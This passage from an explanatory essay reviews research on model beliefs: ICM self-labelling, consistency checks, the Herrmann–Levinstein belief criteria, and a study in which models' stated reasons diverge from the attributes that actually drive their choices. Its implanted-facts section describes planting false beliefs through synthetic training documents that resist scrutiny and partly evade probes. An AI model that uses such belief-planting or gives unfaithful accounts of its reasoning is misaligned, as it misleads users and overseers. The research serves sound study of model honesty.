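A later method uses the model's own expectations to choose between consistent alternatives. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. ("Coherence" here means that a set of labels fits together, not that credences obey the probability axioms.) The model labels a set of examples, such as correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, and then trains on its own labels. The search for labels tries to maximize

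U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − I(D).

D is the set of examples xᵢ with their labels yᵢ, and P is the probability the pretrained model gives a label after seeing the other labeled examples. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the model can predict each label from the others, as when the labels follow a single concept it has learned. I(D) counts violations of a simple logical rule, such as two different answers to one problem both being labeled correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

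Suppose the examples are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each claim. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true. Labeling both reversed claims true would also be consistent, but the model assigns those labels a lower probability, so they get a lower score.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the result if U has risen. It sometimes keeps a worse result to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as it goes on.

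The table shows accuracy on new examples after training on each kind of label, with probes from contrast-consistent search for comparison. All the models were from the Llama 3 family.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
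| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

The reference labels were the correct answers, except in the third task, where they were one person's judgment of each pair. The result on misconceptions is encouraging because "what people commonly say" is a rival concept that the model must also represent well.

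Wen and colleagues then used the method to train a reward model, which scores replies, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

The logical rule contributed less to these results than the method's name suggests. Removing it made little difference on the misconceptions task, but on the helpful-replies task, the search almost always ended with the same label on every example without it. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the success to mutual predictability, which depends on what the model already tends to predict.

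Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Preferring poems that mention the sun is a perfectly consistent rule, but it doesn't match the model's concept of a good poem. They conclude that ICM can elicit only concepts that are "salient" to the pretrained model.

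*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) states a similar condition in general terms. It treats ICM and related methods as ways of raising the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, with the pretrained model as the prior. It proves that self-improvement succeeds when this prior approximates the process that generated the data well. The problem of the prior therefore remains. If a pretrained model were a counter-inductivist, the labels it found most predictable would be counter-inductive too.

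### Answers that survive a change of context

Another proposal is to trust an answer more if it stays the same when irrelevant details change. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) preceded each question with a sentence on the same topic that didn't affect the answer, such as "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, then measured how much the two sets differed. A small difference means high cross-contextual consistency.

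Across 16 models, correct answers tended to be more consistent than wrong ones. On simple arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher on consistency than a random wrong one 91.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Repeating the same question and checking whether the answers agreed gave 86.1%. On hard factual questions the figures were 82.3% and 79.2%, but on high school statistics they were only 59.7% and 57.7%.

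The statistics questions included a large cluster that the models consistently got wrong. Wu and colleagues call these questions "biased" and suggest that they trigger misconceptions many models share. Checking for consistency therefore works best against answers that a model has more or less made up, since these change easily. It can't expose a falsehood the model has learned well, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that "a model can be consistent and still wrong".

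### Implanted facts

Researchers can study well-learned falsehoods by training a model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and included supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then expanded this description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the false claim all the time.

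They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, and tested whether each affected answers to indirect questions. A model with the false baking temperature would use it when asked to write code for a smart oven. The claim also affected estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Training on paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents worked about as well for direct questions but much less well for indirect ones.

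Most of the implanted beliefs also survived scrutiny. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles, belief fell only slightly. In debates with another model that pointed out contradictions, the trained models often argued back, citing details from the false documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. In tests with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, at most 10% of answers switched sides partway through. In one answer about cakes, the model noted that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

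Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internals with probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. Probes trained on other subjects mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. A stricter test used probes trained on a mixture of implanted falsehoods, implanted truths and ordinary facts. These probes could learn any difference that separated falsehoods from truths, and were tested on a claim left out of their training.

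| Kind of claim | Example | Belief survived challenge | Strict probes detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | usually | never |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | usually | in 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | usually | yes |
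| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | often not | yes |

The obvious falsehoods were fragile because they conflicted with much else that the model had learned. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability the original model assigned to a claim predicted fairly well whether the claim would take hold. Internal consistency therefore protects a model mainly against falsehoods that contradict many of its other beliefs, and only if those beliefs are true.

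Starting each document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false weakened belief only in the obvious falsehoods. Models did not form the belief when the training prompt told them to pretend that the claim was true, perhaps because they learned a role instead of a fact. Larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, although all of them are well behind current models.

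### Four conditions for belief

These cases raise two separate questions: whether something inside a model is a belief, and whether that belief is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) addresses the first with four conditions that an internal representation can meet to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where people know the answer and would expect the model to know it.
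- **Coherence:** it obeys the laws of logic and probability, covers combinations of sentences, and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works for different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Some earlier probes, trained on labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", were over 80% accurate. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because of the result Farquhar and colleagues proved. A property such as "true and easy to verify online" may pass both tests, because the statements researchers can label are mostly easy to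 verify.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and checking whether the output changes appropriately. For example, if they change the model's representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain. The four conditions give mixed results when applied to the cases above.

| Condition | "Banana" or "Shed" | Alice's stated opinion | Implanted baking temperature |
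|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | fails, at 50% | fails, since her opinion is random | passes if the model is still right about most other things |
| Coherence | passes for negation, but changes with an irrelevant word | passes for negation, but changes with her opinion | mostly passes |
| Uniformity | works only where the words appear | works only where she gives an opinion | probes trained on other subjects classify such claims as true |
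| Use | no reason to expect it | may help to predict what she would say | affects recipes, code and estimates |

The conditions rule out the random word and Alice's opinion as the model's beliefs about the reviews, but they allow the baking temperature. This is the right result for a theory of belief, since people can sincerely believe false things. But even a representation that met all four conditions perfectly could contain coherent falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on settled questions, so a model can meet this requirement and still be wrong about the unsettled questions that people most want to ask.

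### Choosing between coherent candidates

Correct labels from a trusted source can decide between some equally coherent candidates. A few are enough to distinguish a good probe from its reverse, and labels would soon rule out a probe that tracks a random word. A rival that agrees with the truth on half of all questions has about a one in a thousand chance of matching ten randomly chosen labels, but one that agrees on 99% of questions has a 37% chance of matching a hundred. No number of labels will rule out a rival that differs from the truth only on questions that nobody can label. In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so labels solve the problem where people have them. They would expose the false baking temperature only if someone thought to check it.

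Behaviour can show whether a model acts on what it says. Gabriel Freedman and Francesca Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had a low, medium or high level of four attributes, such as safety and efficacy. From 400 problems per subject, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight a model gave to each attribute. They fitted

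log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ βₖ × (level of attribute k in A − level in B),

where the βs are the weights. The attribute with the largest contribution to the predicted choice counts as its driver.

The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named was the driver only 61.0% of the time. In some of the mismatches, the two attributes mattered almost equally. Freedman and Toni also examined 314 cases, across three settings, where the named attribute and the driver differed. Hiding the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of them, and hiding the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. A model's choices are therefore better evidence of its priorities than the reasons it gives.

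Behavioural tests can also separate belief from pretence. Slocum and colleagues found that a model instructed to treat a false claim as true did so in ordinary conversation, but often abandoned the claim when asked to scrutinize its answers. A model that actually believes the claim, however, acts on it, as in the code for the oven.

Evidence from inside the model could reveal a falsehood that its behaviour doesn't, and the strict probes detected most of the implanted claims. But the probes needed examples people had already labelled true or false. They may also have detected traces of the training method instead of disbelief. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. A falsehood a model picked up from ordinary text might leave no such trace.

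The probes missed every false claim about events after the original training data ended. The model had no earlier knowledge that contradicted the claim about Indonesia and the BRICS group, so neither reasoning nor a search of its activations could be expected to correct it, but someone with access to the news could have corrected it quickly.
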